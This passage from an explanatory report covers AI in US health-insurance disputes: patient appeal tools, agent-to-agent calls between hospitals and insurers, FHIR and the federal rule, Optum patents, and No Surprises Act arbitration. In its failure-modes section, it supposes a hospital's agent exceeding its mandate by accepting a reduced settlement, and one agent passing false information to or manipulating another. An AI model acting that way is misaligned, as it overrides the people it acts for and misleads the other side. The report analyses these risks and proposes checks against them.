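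The letters may matter less than their scores suggest. *Health Insurance Coverage Rule Interpretation Corpus* (2025) notes that some reviewers barely consider them, which makes a generic or inaccurate letter harmless. An excellent letter doesn't help with these reviewers either, so the decision depends on the attached clinic note.

### Tools for patients

Patients can get a draft from a general chatbot by pasting in the denial letter, or they can use a service built for appeals. These services differ in how much they do after the letter is written:

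| Tool | What it does beyond drafting | Price |
|---|---|---|
| General chatbot | Nothing, in ordinary use | Free or by subscription |
| GetMyYes | Explains the denial; the patient sends the appeal | $5 or $20 |
| Counterforce Health | Copies state insurance regulators on appeals | Free to patients |
| Claimable | Sends the appeal by fax and post | $50 |
| Sheer Health | Handles the paperwork and all contact with the insurer | $40 a month or a share of the money recovered |

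GetMyYes' *Health Insurance Appeal Help, Step by Step* says that "nothing is sent automatically". Counterforce compares the denial letter with the patient's policy and outside medical research, according to a November 2025 Stateline story republished by the health magazine POZ. PYMNTS's *Insurance Denials Meet Their Match in AI-Powered Appeals* cites a report that a coordinator at a North Carolina clinic began getting same-day and next-day approvals after she switched from writing appeals by hand to using Counterforce.

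Claimable first checks whether it can take the case. The patient then uploads the denial and answers questions about earlier treatments, and the software searches medical studies, insurance law and past appeals for supporting material. Unell (2026) notes in *AI Denials & AI Appeals*, for example, that if a California regulator has overturned an insurer's demand for an X-ray before an MRI scan, a model can reuse the regulator's wording in a similar case.

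A persuasive appeal letter does not help if a claim was denied because of a clerical error. Mathew Evins, a 68-year-old in Florida, learned 48 hours before back surgery that his insurer would not cover it. His doctor's appeal failed, and so did a letter he wrote with a chatbot. Sheer Health, which uses both staff and AI, then found a coding error in his records, and the insurer approved the surgery about three weeks later. Such cases may be common. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) reports that administrative problems made up 25% of the reasons insurers gave for denying in-network claims, while lack of medical necessity made up only 5%. Another 36% were classed as "other".

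### What Claimable's success rate measures

Claimable and its founders have reported success rates ranging from 75% to 87%. The company reported 80% for its pilot, and its *Beginner's Guide to Patient Appeals* gives 85%. Co-founder Zach Veigulis gave 87% in Corridor Business Journal's *AI-powered platform helps patients fight denied insurance claims*, and chief executive Warris Bokhari gave 75% in WABE's *AI-powered tool Claimable helps patients fight insurance claim denials*.

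*3rd player enters the AI arms race between payers and health systems* (Becker's, 2026) gives the clearest count of patients behind a reported success rate. It reports that about 4,000 patients had used Claimable and about three in four had their denials reversed, which would be roughly 3,000 reversals. It is unclear whether the 4,000 includes people who never sent an appeal or were still waiting for an answer.

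These patients are also a selected group. In April 2026, Claimable could automate appeals for 28 conditions and 90 treatments, according to PYMNTS. Suppose insurers grant 80% of appeals over migraine drugs and 20% of all others, whoever writes the letter. A company that accepts only migraine cases would then report an 80% success rate even though its letters make no difference.

Outside pressure may explain some of the reversals. Claimable sometimes sends appeals to executives, politicians and journalists as well as to the insurer. In one case the insurer reversed its denial within a day, after the appeal went to a senator, a governor, the insurer's chief executive and Mark Cuban, a Claimable investor who emailed the head of the patient's employer. *AI Fights Insurance Denials* (2025), an NBC News report, describes a patient, Nixdorf, who had waited nine months for a drug. Her insurer approved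 it two days after her AI-assisted appeal also went to state and federal officials. These cases don't show whether the same letters would have worked without the famous or powerful recipients.

### How often appeals succeed in general

Claimable describes its 80% as 1.6 times the average and its 85% as 1.7 times the average, which implies that about half of all appeals succeed. IBTimes UK's *Health Insurance Denied Your Claim?* reports a similar figure, 52%, from a 2022 survey by Miranda Yaver of the University of Pittsburgh. But the rate differs so much between types of coverage that a single average is a poor yardstick:

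| Coverage and type of denial | Share appealed | Result of appeals |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, prior authorization, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% won at least in part |
| Traditional Medicare, prior authorization, 2022 | 6.4% | 28.7% won |
| HealthCare.gov plans, in-network claims, 2024 | 0.3% | 34% won |
| Private insurance, prior authorization, 2025 survey | About half of all denials | 30% won the recommended care; a quarter won different care |
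| Private insurance, claims, 2025 survey | About half of all denials | 33% had their bill reduced or cancelled |

The Medicare figures come from KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). The HealthCare.gov figures come from KFF's report on plans sold through that federal website. The report puts the share of appealed denials that insurers upheld at 66%, but its published counts give 63%, perhaps because regulators withhold small numbers. The survey figures come from the Commonwealth Fund's *How Health Insurance Coverage Denials Affect Americans*, which covers 4,589 adults with private insurance, including employer plans.

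Claimable's 75% rate is twice the rate for HealthCare.gov plans but below the rate for Medicare Advantage. Neither comparison is fair, because the rates for those plans aren't limited to the drugs and conditions that Claimable accepts. A fair test would compare appeals written with and without the tool for similar denials from the same insurers. None of the published rates comes with such a comparison.

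The sources for the 0.3% and "about half" figures count different things. Insurers' data include every denied claim, even duplicates and claims with missing information, and most patients probably never notice those denials. Survey respondents recall denials that mattered to them or their families. The common statement that fewer than 1% of denials are appealed therefore exaggerates how passive patients are when an insurer refuses something they want.

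People's choice of which denials to appeal may not fully explain Medicare Advantage's high reversal rate. If it did, insurers whose members appeal the smallest share of denials would be expected to reverse the most. Kaiser's members appealed only 1.6% of denials, the lowest share among the large insurers, but won 51% of those appeals, also the lowest share. Kaiser is unusual in generally running its own hospitals, so its doctors and reviewers may agree more often from the start. KFF adds that a reversal may mean only that the first request lacked a document.

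Making appeals cheaper could lower their success rate and still help more patients. If 100 patients appeal and 80 win, the success rate is 80%. If free appeal letters lead another 200 patients to appeal and 70 of them win, the rate falls to 50%, but 150 patients have had a denial reversed instead of 80.

### What patients risk, and what they can check

Many people in the Commonwealth Fund survey who didn't appeal thought it would make no difference, doubted that they had the right, or didn't know whom to contact. A tool that explains the denial in plain English and gives the deadline removes two of those obstacles for a few dollars or nothing. It can also make appealing easier for someone with a weak case. Jeff Levin-Scherz, a Harvard physician, warned that AI could make it easier to request unnecessary treatment, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Why prior authorization could become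 an AI ‘arms race’*.

To use these tools, the patient hands over her diagnosis, treatment history and insurance details. GetMyYes says it never uses files to train AI and normally deletes guests' uploads within 24 hours. Claimable says it encrypts data and complies with HIPAA, the federal health-privacy law. HIPAA applies to insurers, providers and the companies that work for them, but generally not to a consumer chatbot into which a patient pastes her own records. If she escalates her case by writing to a journalist or the head of her employer, the letter may also reveal an illness she had kept private at work.

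A drugmaker may also pay the service. Claimable has signed deals with four drugmakers to appeal for patients whose insurers have refused treatment, and a drugmaker earns money when an appeal succeeds. The patient and the drugmaker both want the insurer to pay, but the drugmaker has no reason to tell the patient if a cheaper drug would work just as well.

Carmel Shachar, who directs Harvard's health law clinic, doubts that patients can "properly supervise the AI", because an impressive letter may misstate the medicine in ways they can't recognize. Veigulis, in *Revealed*, says that AI alone creates Claimable's appeals, that other models check them for errors, and that the company doesn't expect patients to be experts. Patients can still review the draft and flag problems, and staff are available if needed. A second model may catch an invented trial, but it can't detect that the patient stopped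 a drug after two weeks instead of two months unless her records or answers say so. The patient knows her own history, so she should check every date, drug and symptom in the draft. She needs her doctor's office to check the medical claims and citations, which takes some of the time the tool was supposed to save the office.

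## What happens when one side's software contacts the other's

After a hospital writes an appeal, it has to send it to the insurer and later find out what happened. The hospital's software can now send the document or call to check on it, and the insurer's software can receive the document or answer the call. This is an agent-to-agent exchange, in which programs act for both the payer and the provider or patient. The payer's program can be as simple as a phone menu that reads out a claim's status, with no language model.

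Most exchanges that companies have described only retrieve information, such as whether a patient's plan is active or whether the insurer has paid a claim. A few produce a decision, such as permission for an operation. But even a wrong answer to a simple question could lose a hospital the whole payment for the colon operation, if its program wrongly records that no authorization is needed.

### How much of this exists

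The evidence ranges from working systems to patent filings:

| Stage | Exchange | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| In use | SuperDial's voice agents and payers' automated phone lines | Information |
| In use | Ensemble's radiology requests to a national payer | Authorization decisions |
| Piloted | UnitedHealth's Optum Real at a Minneapolis hospital system | Authorization requests and claims |
| Announced | Optum's matching tools for hospitals and payers | Authorization requests and reviews |
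| Announced | Guardian Life's phone agents | Information and payments |
| Announced | SuperDial's planned network for direct exchange between agents | Information |
| In patent filings | Optum's programs for requests and reviews | Authorization decisions |

Ensemble's fully automated radiology requests are the clearest case of two programs reaching a decision, but they cover only one specialty and one payer. Researchers have also simulated disputes between payers' and providers' agents, but these simulations don't show that such agents are used in real disputes.

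The pilot took place at Allina Health. PYMNTS's *Hospital Group Says UnitedHealth AI System Reduces Claims Denials* reports that Optum Real sped up authorization requests there and reduced denials "meaningfully". That word is vague, and Allina is not a neutral judge because Optum, UnitedHealth's health services company, calls it a "key co innovation partner".

Optum also sells prior authorization tools to both hospitals and payers. The hospital's tool determines when a request is needed, gathers the documents and submits them automatically, according to Becker's *Optum rolls out AI-powered prior authorization tools for payers, providers*. HIT Consultant (2026) reported at the February launch that the payer's tool cuts review times by 56%, under a policy that forbids AI to deny coverage automatically. If a hospital and a payer both bought these tools, Optum's software would prepare the request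 and help review it, and a person would handle any denial. A hospital could use Optum's software to request authorization from UnitedHealthcare, which has the same parent company as Optum.

Optum reports that hospitals using software from Humata Health, its partner on the hospital tool, got approval for 96% of requests on the first attempt. Health plans initially approve about 90% of requests anyway, so the improvement may be modest. Humata's customers may also send easier requests than other hospitals do.

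Calls to Guardian Life, an insurer with a large dental business, could become automated at both ends without anyone planning it. *AI agents are already calling insurers, warns Guardian Life tech chief* (Insurance Business, 2026) was published on October 9. Four weeks later, Guardian announced that agents from Sierra, an AI start-up, would handle about 1 million calls a year to check dental benefits, along with payments and questions about claims. Dina (2026) reports in *Guardian hands 1 million dental calls a year to Sierra's AI agents* that Guardian has given no targets or financial terms. Dental offices often make such calls, so if some of them use agents, some calls will have no person on the line.

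### A phone call between two programs

Suppose the hospital has filed its $38,400 claim for the colon patient and heard nothing for three weeks. Its voice agent phones the insurer and reaches an automated line. The agent first identifies the hospital by its tax number and its National Provider Identifier, a ten-digit number the government assigns to providers. It can speak the digits or send keypad tones. A well-designed agent would also say that it is an AI program and name the hospital it is calling for.

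The insurer's line then authenticates the caller, usually by checking those numbers against its files and asking for the patient's member number and date of birth. This is weak proof of identity, because anyone can look up a provider's identifier in a public federal registry, and anyone with a copy of the patient's paperwork may know the rest.

Next the agent asks for the status of the claim. The insurer's program looks it up and reads out that the insurer has paid $20,000, with a code for the reason. The agent transcribes the reply and checks it against the list of facts the billing office needs. If the program can't explain why the insurer paid for a cheaper type of stay, the agent has to ask for a person or end the call.

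Finally, the agent enters the amount, the reason, the time and the call's reference number in the hospital's billing system, and the insurer's system makes its own entry. The $20,000 figure has moved from one database to another by being spoken over the phone. SuperDial, a company whose agents make such calls for billing offices, also finds this strange. Its press release, which Business News This Week carried in November 2026, describes one bot calling another to ask for "information that lives on a screen".

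### What SuperDial's figures measure

SuperDial says in a release that its agents have completed more than 10 million calls to insurers. The release doesn't separate calls that reached an automated line from calls that reached a person, so the 10 million is not a count of agent-to-agent exchanges.

SuperDial, which sells these calls, also reports that its agents average about 4 minutes per call attempt when the payer's line is automated and 17 minutes or more when they reach a human representative. These figures cover only requests in which the agent got the information it needed. The averages are per attempt, so a request that takes three calls to an automated line uses about 12 minutes. Automated lines probably also get the easier questions.

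The missing number is how often the automated line gives an answer. Suppose that a hospital's agent always tries that line first, for 4 minutes, and calls a person for 17 minutes only if it fails. If the line answers a share *p* of the questions, the average time per question is

4 + 17(1 − *p*) minutes.

If the line answers half the questions, the average is 12.5 minutes. If it answers fewer than 24% of them, the agent would finish sooner by asking for a person every time. But an agent's time costs the hospital little, so the insurer may save more, because its staff no longer have to take the call.

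### Why some payers turn AI callers away

Some insurers have started to reject calls from AI agents, according to SuperDial's *Why Are Insurance Payors Starting to Reject AI Agent Calls?*, an undated company blog post. SuperDial attributes this to badly designed agents, which get lost in phone menus, misunderstand how benefits work and drag out calls that should take a few minutes. It says dozens of them can overwhelm a call center. SuperDial names no insurer and gives no count of rejected calls, and it has a commercial reason to blame its rivals' agents.

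The complaint is still plausible. An agent can wait on hold or repeat a question at almost no cost to the hospital, while the insurer pays a person to answer. Insurers also have to protect privacy, because HIPAA requires them to verify who is asking before they release a patient's information. They may also have a less respectable motive, since turning callers away makes it harder for hospitals to chase unpaid claims and lets insurers keep their money longer.

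SuperDial says that insurers accept its calls because it tells them how many to expect, calls from stable numbers that they can recognize, and searches electronic sources first. It claims to have shortened some calls about benefits by a third or more. In November it turned this approach into a product called Agent-to-Agent RCM, for "revenue cycle management", the industry's term for billing and collection. The product tries an electronic transaction, a payer's website or an automated fax, then calls only for what is still missing. Despite the product's name, the company describes direct exchange between agents as a long-term ambition.

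### Sending data instead of speech

Hospitals and insurers could exchange this information without a phone call long before language models existed. Under HIPAA, the federal health department adopted standard electronic messages with fixed fields, which the industry calls by number. A hospital sends a 270 to ask whether a patient has coverage and gets back a 271. It sends a 276 to ask about a claim and gets back a 277. A 276 and a 277, which two computers can exchange in seconds, could have replaced the phone call about the colon claim.

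People still phone because the reply may be too vague to act on. If it is "in process", for example, the billing office still doesn't know why payment is delayed. The message for prior authorization, the 278, has fields for the diagnosis and the procedure but little room for the clinical evidence, so staff often send that separately by fax or through a website.

Newer interfaces deal with the evidence as well. They use Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR), a standard that gives each piece of health data, such as a diagnosis or a prescription, a defined format. A request passes through three steps:

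1. When the surgeon orders the colon operation, the hospital's record system sends the order to the insurer's system, which replies that the plan requires authorization and lists the documents it needs.
2. The record system loads the insurer's questionnaire and fills in what it can from the patient's record. Staff answer the rest.
3. The record system submits the request with its evidence. The insurer's system returns an approval, a denial or a notice that a reviewer needs more time.

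In the invented case, the questionnaire would have had a field for failed courses of antibiotics. An empty field would have shown the hospital what was missing before it sent the request, and the insurer might never have issued the first denial.

None of these steps requires a language model, although a hospital may use one to fill in the questionnaire from the doctor's notes. If the model invented a finding, the insurer would still receive it in a valid format. The interfaces also cannot settle the dispute over the definition of sepsis.

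### What the federal rule requires

In January 2024, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) issued a rule on interoperability and prior authorization, CMS-0057-F. It applies to Medicare Advantage, Medicaid, the Children's Health Insurance Program, and plans on the federal marketplace.

The rule's first requirements took effect on January 1, 2026. Payers must decide urgent requests within 72 hours and standard ones within seven days, and must explain denials in detail, as *Streamlining Prior Authorization with Generative AI* sets out. Marketplace plans are exempt from the time limits. Payers must also offer FHIR interfaces by 2027, most of them by January 1. Matt Cunningham of Availity, a company that connects payers with providers, discusses this deadline in MedCity News' *AI Is Fueling a New Arms Race in Healthcare*. John Kontor, an Optum executive, told Becker's that Optum released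 its tools when it did partly because policy changes, including this rule, had "accelerated everyone's urgency".

The rule has large gaps. As issued by CMS, it excludes prescription drugs and employers' health plans, so it would not help the colon patient if she has insurance through her job. Insurers' trade associations have made a broader but voluntary pledge to speed up authorization. The rule requires payers to offer the interfaces, but hospitals can still use phone and fax. It also sets a deadline for the payer's answer but does not specify whether software or a person must give it.

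### What A2A and MCP would add

Two newer protocols, usable in any industry, standardize how AI agents connect to other systems. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in 2024, gives an agent a standard way to use outside tools and data. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google released in 2025, lets agents from different companies describe what they can do, hand each other tasks and report progress.

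A hospital's agent could use MCP to search the patient's record and reach the insurer's FHIR interface. It could then use A2A to send the insurer's agent an appeal and receive a status such as "working" or "input required". This would be most useful in a dispute that takes several rounds and doesn't fit a questionnaire, such as the one over sepsis.

The protocols don't supply the medical content. A2A has no definition of sepsis and no rule about who may approve an operation, so hospitals and insurers would still need FHIR for the data and a contract to establish who has authority. A secure connection also doesn't prevent one agent from passing on false information or manipulating the other. The federal rule requires neither protocol.

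### UnitedHealth's patent filings

UnitedHealth's patents have drawn the most attention to the idea of one company automating both sides of a dispute. Health Care Uncovered summarizes a white paper by the Center for Health & Democracy Education Fund, an advocacy group that wants to prohibit AI from making decisions that alter care. The group says filings by UnitedHealth subsidiaries describe technology for writing authorization requests, approving or denying them, appealing denials and reviewing the appeals.

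Four filings by Optum support part of that description. One is a patent application for a program that would tell a provider whether to seek authorization. The program uses past claims to calculate how often providers applied for authorization for a procedure, and how often payers refused to pay because the provider had not applied. If the figures pass set thresholds, it recommends applying. The patent office issued a final rejection of the application in September 2025, according to Prosecution Insights' *Methods, Systems, and Computer Program Products for Predicting When Prior Authorization Is Required*. Payers' new interfaces should make much of this guesswork unnecessary, because they can return the payer's rule on whether authorization is required.

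IPqwery, a patent database, lists two more. One, an international application from July 2026, describes a program that predicts a code for an authorization request, compares it with a code found in the attached data, and passes on an expanded request if the two match. A hospital could use the program before sending a request, or a payer could use it after receiving one. The other, a US patent granted the same month, is for reviews of medical necessity. Its model selects a criterion for judging a patient's care and ranks the details in the patient's record by how much each contributed to that choice, so that software can highlight them.

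Prosecution Insights' patent application *System and Methods for Automated Permissioning of Medical Procedures and Tests* describes a program that sits between the provider and the payer. The intermediary's computer takes the record from the provider and extracts the relevant parts, which a model turns into a score. If the score reaches a threshold, the program preapproves the procedure. It then writes a summary of the criteria that affected the result and sends it to the payer's computer. In March 2026 the examiner rejected the patent claims as an abstract idea that runs on ordinary computers, but the application is still pending.

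A patent lets its owner stop others from using an invention but doesn't require the owner to build it, and a rejected application doesn't stop a company from using its own method. These documents therefore don't show whether UnitedHealth uses any of the four programs, and the advocacy group also says that patents don't prove a program is in use. None of the four covers appeals, so the group based that part of its description on its own reading of other filings.

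### Where an exchange can fail

Someone who knows a hospital's identifiers and a patient's details could have an agent pose as the hospital and collect the patient's medical information. Stable phone numbers help an insurer recognize regular callers, but a fraudster can fake caller ID. An insurer that doubts a caller can call the hospital back at a number already on file. Electronic channels allow stronger proof of identity, because each organization can hold a digital certificate that the other's system checks before releasing any information.

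Even a genuine agent may lack the authority for what it does. The hospital may have set up its agent to ask about the colon claim, but the agent might accept an offer from the insurer's program to close the case at $20,000. The hospital can guard against this by giving the agent a written mandate that the insurer can inspect. The mandate might let the agent ask about claims and file documents but require a named employee to approve any change of code, reduced payment or withdrawn appeal.

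Some designs let software submit appeals that no person has read. The patent filing *System and Method for Automated Generation of Appeals Letters* describes software that scores its own letters, submits those that reach a threshold and sends only the rest to a person. A fluent letter containing a false statement could score well and go out unread. Requiring someone to check the facts and sign each letter before it is submitted would address this.

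A number misheard on a call can spread into both sides' records. Suppose the insurer has approved 15 therapy sessions and the hospital's agent hears 50. The agent enters 50 in the hospital's system and repeats it in the next request, and the insurer's program copies it into its own notes. A clerk who compares the two records will then take the matching numbers as confirmation. Reading numbers back digit by digit would catch many such errors. Each entry should also link to its source, whether a recording or an electronic message, so that the clerk can see that both numbers came from the same call.

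Two programs can also keep answering each other without settling the claim. The insurer's program requests the surgeon's notes, the hospital's program sends them, and the insurer's program misses the relevant passage and requests them again. Cunningham, writing in MedCity News, describes a similar scenario in which one system supports an MRI scan, the other flags it, and the two enter a "continuous loop of escalation, audits, and appeals", though he doesn't report an actual case. The loop would stop if both programs had to pass the case to named people after two rounds with no new facts. The patient's deadline to appeal would pause until one of those people replied.

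If the hospital and the insurer later disagree about what happened, each will consult its own log. The hospital's log may show an approval that the insurer's does not, and a reference number proves only that a call took place. Cunningham wants clinicians on both sides to be able to trace each recommendation to the criteria behind it, which would also benefit Availity's business. A common log would have to go further and give both sides identical, time-stamped copies of every message, along with the version of the plan's criteria that applied and the name of any person who approved the result. The patient should also be able to get a copy, since she may need it for an external review.

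## Bargaining over the price, and whether a deal made by software binds

Even when their message logs match, a hospital and an insurer may disagree about what the treatment is worth. If they have a contract, they may argue over the price when they renew it or when one accuses the other of breaking it. They can take a contract dispute to private arbitration, and the American Arbitration Association's *Healthcare Dispute Resolution* page lists special rules for cases between payers and providers. Without a contract, they bargain over individual bills after treatment. Patients can also ask a hospital to accept less than it billed them.

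Most of the evidence concerns bills without a contract, because federal law sets a procedure for many of them and the government publishes the results.

### From the first payment to arbitration

Suppose that the hospital in the colon case belongs to the patient's network but her anesthesiologist doesn't. He could once have billed her for whatever her plan didn't pay. Since January 2022 the No Surprises Act has banned such surprise bills for emergency care, air ambulances and other out-of-network care at in-network facilities. The patient pays her share under the plan, and the anesthesiologist must get the rest from the insurer. CMS's *Federal Independent Dispute Resolution Operations Final Rule* (2026) describes the main steps:

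1. The insurer sends him a first payment or a notice that it won't pay. It also tells him its qualifying payment amount, which Mondaq's *No Surprises Act* defines as the median of the insurer's contracted rates for that service, specialty and region.
2. If he wants more, he can open a negotiation that lasts 30 business days.
3. If the negotiation fails, either side can start arbitration. Each submits an offer, and a private firm certified by the government picks one of the two. It can't choose a figure in between.

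Each side pays the government a $15 fee per dispute. The fee was $115 for disputes started before June 11, 2026, according to Legal 500's *Important Federal IDR Operational Updates Continue To Be Implemented This Month* (2026). The arbitration firm charges a separate fee (Holland & Knight, 2026). A side that fails to pay or to submit an offer loses by default if the other side has done both.

Many parties have told CMS that the negotiation is often a formality. Once the government's website can handle it, the new rule will require whoever receives a negotiation notice to send a formal response by the 15th business day. The rule doesn't change the standard for choosing between offers, according to National Law Review.

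### How the choice between two offers shapes both of them

Suppose the insurer offers $1,000, the anesthesiologist asks for $2,400, and the arbitrator privately thinks the work was worth $1,500. If the arbitrator picks the closer offer, the insurer wins, because its offer is $500 away and the doctor's is $900 away. If the doctor had asked for $1,900, his offer would have been only $400 away, and he would have received $1,900 instead of $1,000.

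Neither side knows the arbitrator's estimate in advance. Say that both expect it to fall somewhere between $1,000 and $2,000, with every figure equally likely. The doctor wins if the estimate is above the midpoint of the two offers. If he asks for *P* and the insurer offers *I*, his average payment is

*I* + (*P* − *I*) × (his chance of winning).

With the insurer at $1,000, he does best by asking for $2,000:

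| Doctor asks for | Estimate he needs | Chance of winning | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,600 | Above $1,300 | 70% | $1,420 |
| $2,000 | Above $1,500 | 50% | $1,500 |
| $2,400 | Above $1,700 | 30% | $1,420 |

The insurer faces the same problem in reverse. Against a $2,000 request, it pays $1,500 on average if it offers $1,000, and $1,580 if it offers $600 or $1,400. The rule therefore discourages offers outside the range that an arbitrator might find reasonable, but the two sides' best offers are still at opposite ends of that range. If they could narrow the range to between $1,400 and $1,600, their best offers would be only $200 apart, and they might settle to save the fees. A program that predicts arbitrators' decisions well could lead to more settlements this way if both sides trust its predictions.

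Real insurers may be offering too little to win. In this example, an insurer that offered $300 against $2,000 would lose 85% of the time, and providers won the same share of actual decisions in late 2025. According to CMS's *Supplemental Background on Federal Independent Dispute Resolution Public Use Files*, insurers often base their offers on the qualifying payment amount, while providers often base theirs on past out-of-network payments and in-network rates. But the win rate alone doesn't show that insurers offer too little, because providers would also win often if arbitrators overvalued doctors' work.

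In August 2026 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that the government had wrongly told insurers to include "ghost rates" in their benchmark. These are contract prices for services the provider doesn't perform, and nobody negotiated them. If an insurer's real rates are $900, $1,000 and $1,100, the median is $1,000, but adding two ghost rates of $400 lowers it to $900. The court also objected to leaving out bonus payments. Mondaq reports that the government is reviewing the decision and expects to issue new guidance.

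### Who files disputes, and who wins

Providers and insurers started 2.56 million disputes in 2025, about 115 times the government's original estimate, according to Mondaq's *No Surprises Here*. Providers or their representatives start nearly all of them. CMS gives these figures:

| | January to June 2025 | July to December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Disputes started | 1,186,812 | 1,372,563 |
| Share in which the other side challenged eligibility | 40% | 42% |
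| Payment decisions | 1,082,247 | 1,145,039 |
| Share won by providers | 88% | 85% |
| Share decided by default | 22% | 17% |

The providers' share of wins had risen from 81% in 2023, according to *The No Surprises Act IDR Process*, an analysis by Georgetown CHIR, a health insurance research center. Defaults, which result from missed deadlines or unpaid fees, explain little of the providers' success. In late 2025, providers won 90% of defaults, but also 84% of the other decisions.

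Arbitration firms found 19% of disputes ineligible in the second half of 2025. The usual reasons were that a state's own procedure applied, or that the filer had not waited the required 90 days after an earlier decision on a similar service. Insurers challenged more than twice as many disputes as the firms rejected, which means many of the challenges must have failed. Some of the disputes the firms accepted may still have been ineligible, because the firms can make mistakes when the parties give them incomplete information.

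Awards are also high compared with contract rates. Mondaq reports that the median award in 2025 was nearly four times the qualifying payment amount, though ghost rates may have made that benchmark too low. It warns that doctors may have less reason to join a network if arbitration pays more than a contract.

Estimates of the overall effect depend on what the analyst counts. TechTarget's *Study* reports a Georgetown estimate that the arbitration process added $22.4 billion in costs over four years. HaloMD, which earns its money by running disputes for providers, claims that the Act saves between $978 million and $3.95 billion a year on out-of-network emergency care, compared with spending before the law. Its analysis leaves out the effect on in-network rates.

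Critics have also questioned the arbitrators' impartiality. In November 2026 the government refused to recertify two arbitration firms, Island Peer Review Organization and Network Medical Review Company. Insurers welcomed the decision, and both firms said they could appeal (Pifer Parduhn, 2026, *CMS ousts 2 No Surprises arbiters as critics question impartiality*).

### What software does in these disputes

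A few companies file most of the disputes. HaloMD and two large physician companies, Team Health and SCP Health, started 38% of the disputes filed in the second half of 2025, and the top ten filers started 66%. Filers can put several services into one batched dispute, and batches made up 31% of payment decisions. For negotiations beginning on or after November 1, 2026, the new rule limits a batch to 50 items, according to Groom Law Group's *CMS Announces Updates Regarding IDR Operations and Portal* (2026).

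Software makes filing on this scale easier, but the filers reveal little about the software they use. HaloMD's *Fifth Circuit Cites Unlawfully Calculated QPAs* (2026) mentions "proprietary technology" and "advanced analytics" without explaining whether programs choose the cases, set the offers or answer the insurers. The government's website also runs automatic checks, including one for duplicate disputes.

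There is good data for automating the choice of cases. CMS publishes the offers and the result for each payment decision, and the files released in July 2026 name the arbitration firm for the first time. A model could estimate the likely award for a bill, subtract what the insurer has already paid and the cost of arbitration, and file only if the result is positive. The lower government fee would change some of its choices. If the expected gain is $80 after the arbitration firm's charge, filing would be expected to lose $35 with a $115 government fee but earn $65 with a $15 fee.

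Insurers also use software to price bills. Plaintiffs in a Massachusetts antitrust case accuse them of using tools from Zelis, a payment technology company, to reduce what they pay providers. On September 30 a judge dismissed the claims against Aetna because the complaint didn't plausibly allege that Aetna used the tools (Clough, 2026, *Aetna Escapes Zelis Repricing Tool Antitrust Case*). In the state regulators' survey, the few insurers that reported AI for out-of-network negotiations all required a person to intervene.

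None of this documents two programs settling a price entirely on their own. CMS counts settlements among its closed disputes, but its summary doesn't show whether people or software reached them, so some could have been automated.

### What insurers allege about HaloMD, and what courts have decided

HaloMD started 1% of disputed claims in 2023 and has since become the largest filer. Several large insurers have sued it, alleging that it floods the system with ineligible disputes. HaloMD denies wrongdoing and says it protects doctors from insurers' low offers.

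The most detailed ruling came in a California lawsuit brought by Anthem Blue Cross, which belongs to the insurer Elevance Health. Anthem alleged that HaloMD and several providers had started more than 1,500 arbitrations between January 2024 and August 2025, and that about 47% were ineligible. It said the volume was meant to overwhelm its claims staff and confuse arbitrators, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *California judge dismisses Elevance's No Surprises Act lawsuit against HaloMD*. The 47% is Anthem's own count and may include disputes that arbitrators accepted, so it isn't comparable with the 19% that arbitrators rejected nationally.

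Judge Karen Scott dismissed the case on April 9, 2026. She ruled that Anthem's allegations, even if true, did not describe the kind of fraud that allows a court to cancel an award, and that the No Surprises Act otherwise bars courts from reviewing awards. She did not decide whether HaloMD had lied about eligibility. She dismissed Anthem's state-law claims without prejudice, so Anthem can bring them again. Her order appears in Radiology Partners' *Notice of Supplemental Authority* (2026), a filing by a physician company that UnitedHealthcare is suing over similar allegations. The company's lawyers wrongly told the judge in that case that she had dismissed every claim "with prejudice", meaning for good.

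| State | Insurer suing HaloMD | Result |
|---|---|---|
| California | Anthem Blue Cross | Judge dismissed the federal claims for good in April 2026, but Anthem may refile the state claims |
| Texas | Blue Cross Blue Shield of Texas | Judge dismissed all claims for good in May 2026, and the insurer appealed |
| Georgia | Blue Cross Blue Shield Healthcare Plan of Georgia | Judge dismissed the case for good in July 2026, and the insurer's parent, Elevance, said it would appeal |
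| Ohio | Community Insurance Company | Judge heard arguments in March 2026 but had not ruled by the time of the Georgia decision |

The date of the Texas ruling comes from *Defendants' Fourth Notice of Supplemental Authority* (2026), a filing in the Ohio case. Olsen (2026), in *Judge tosses another No Surprises lawsuit against HaloMD*, counted the Georgia case as HaloMD's third recent win. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *Fourth Court Rejects Insurers' No Surprises Act Litigation Campaign* covers the appeals and the status of the Ohio case.

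In the Georgia case, the insurer claimed that HaloMD had won close to $6 million in improper awards. Judge Thomas Thrash said a conspiracy across thousands of cases was less plausible than "a consistent practice of submitting lowball offers" by Elevance. He was comparing two explanations for the facts in the complaint and had not held a trial on Elevance's offers, so his remark is not a finding against Elevance. The insurer's claims against HaloMD are also only allegations.

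On September 17, 2026, another federal appeals court, the Second Circuit, ruled that a surgery practice with more than $3 million in unpaid awards could not sue Cigna to collect them. According to Mondaq, the practice can only complain to regulators. In the states the Second Circuit covers, a provider can therefore win an award that the insurer can hardly overturn, yet be unable to enforce it through a federal lawsuit.

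### Whether an AI arbitrator could settle the price

The AAA launched the AI Arbitrator, a tool for construction disputes that summarizes the evidence, analyzes the issues and drafts a decision. A human arbitrator then reviews the draft, revises it if necessary and issues the decision. National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026) reported in May that the tool handled only two-party construction cases decided on documents, with claims of up to $25,000. The AAA planned to extend it to payer-provider cases next, because they are numerous and often small.

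The AAA advertises cost savings of 35% to 45% from the tool, a figure that National Law Review traces to early testing. Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) notes that the tool had not issued its first award as of March 2026. How much it would save in a dispute over an anesthesia bill is unknown.

Both sides must agree to use the AI Arbitrator, whereas the No Surprises Act lets either side force the other into arbitration before a certified firm. According to the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* page, the parties can correct the AI's summary of the case but never see its draft decision. The human arbitrator sees the draft and may find it as hard to ignore as an insurer's reviewer finds a recommendation to deny a claim.

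### Bills that patients owe

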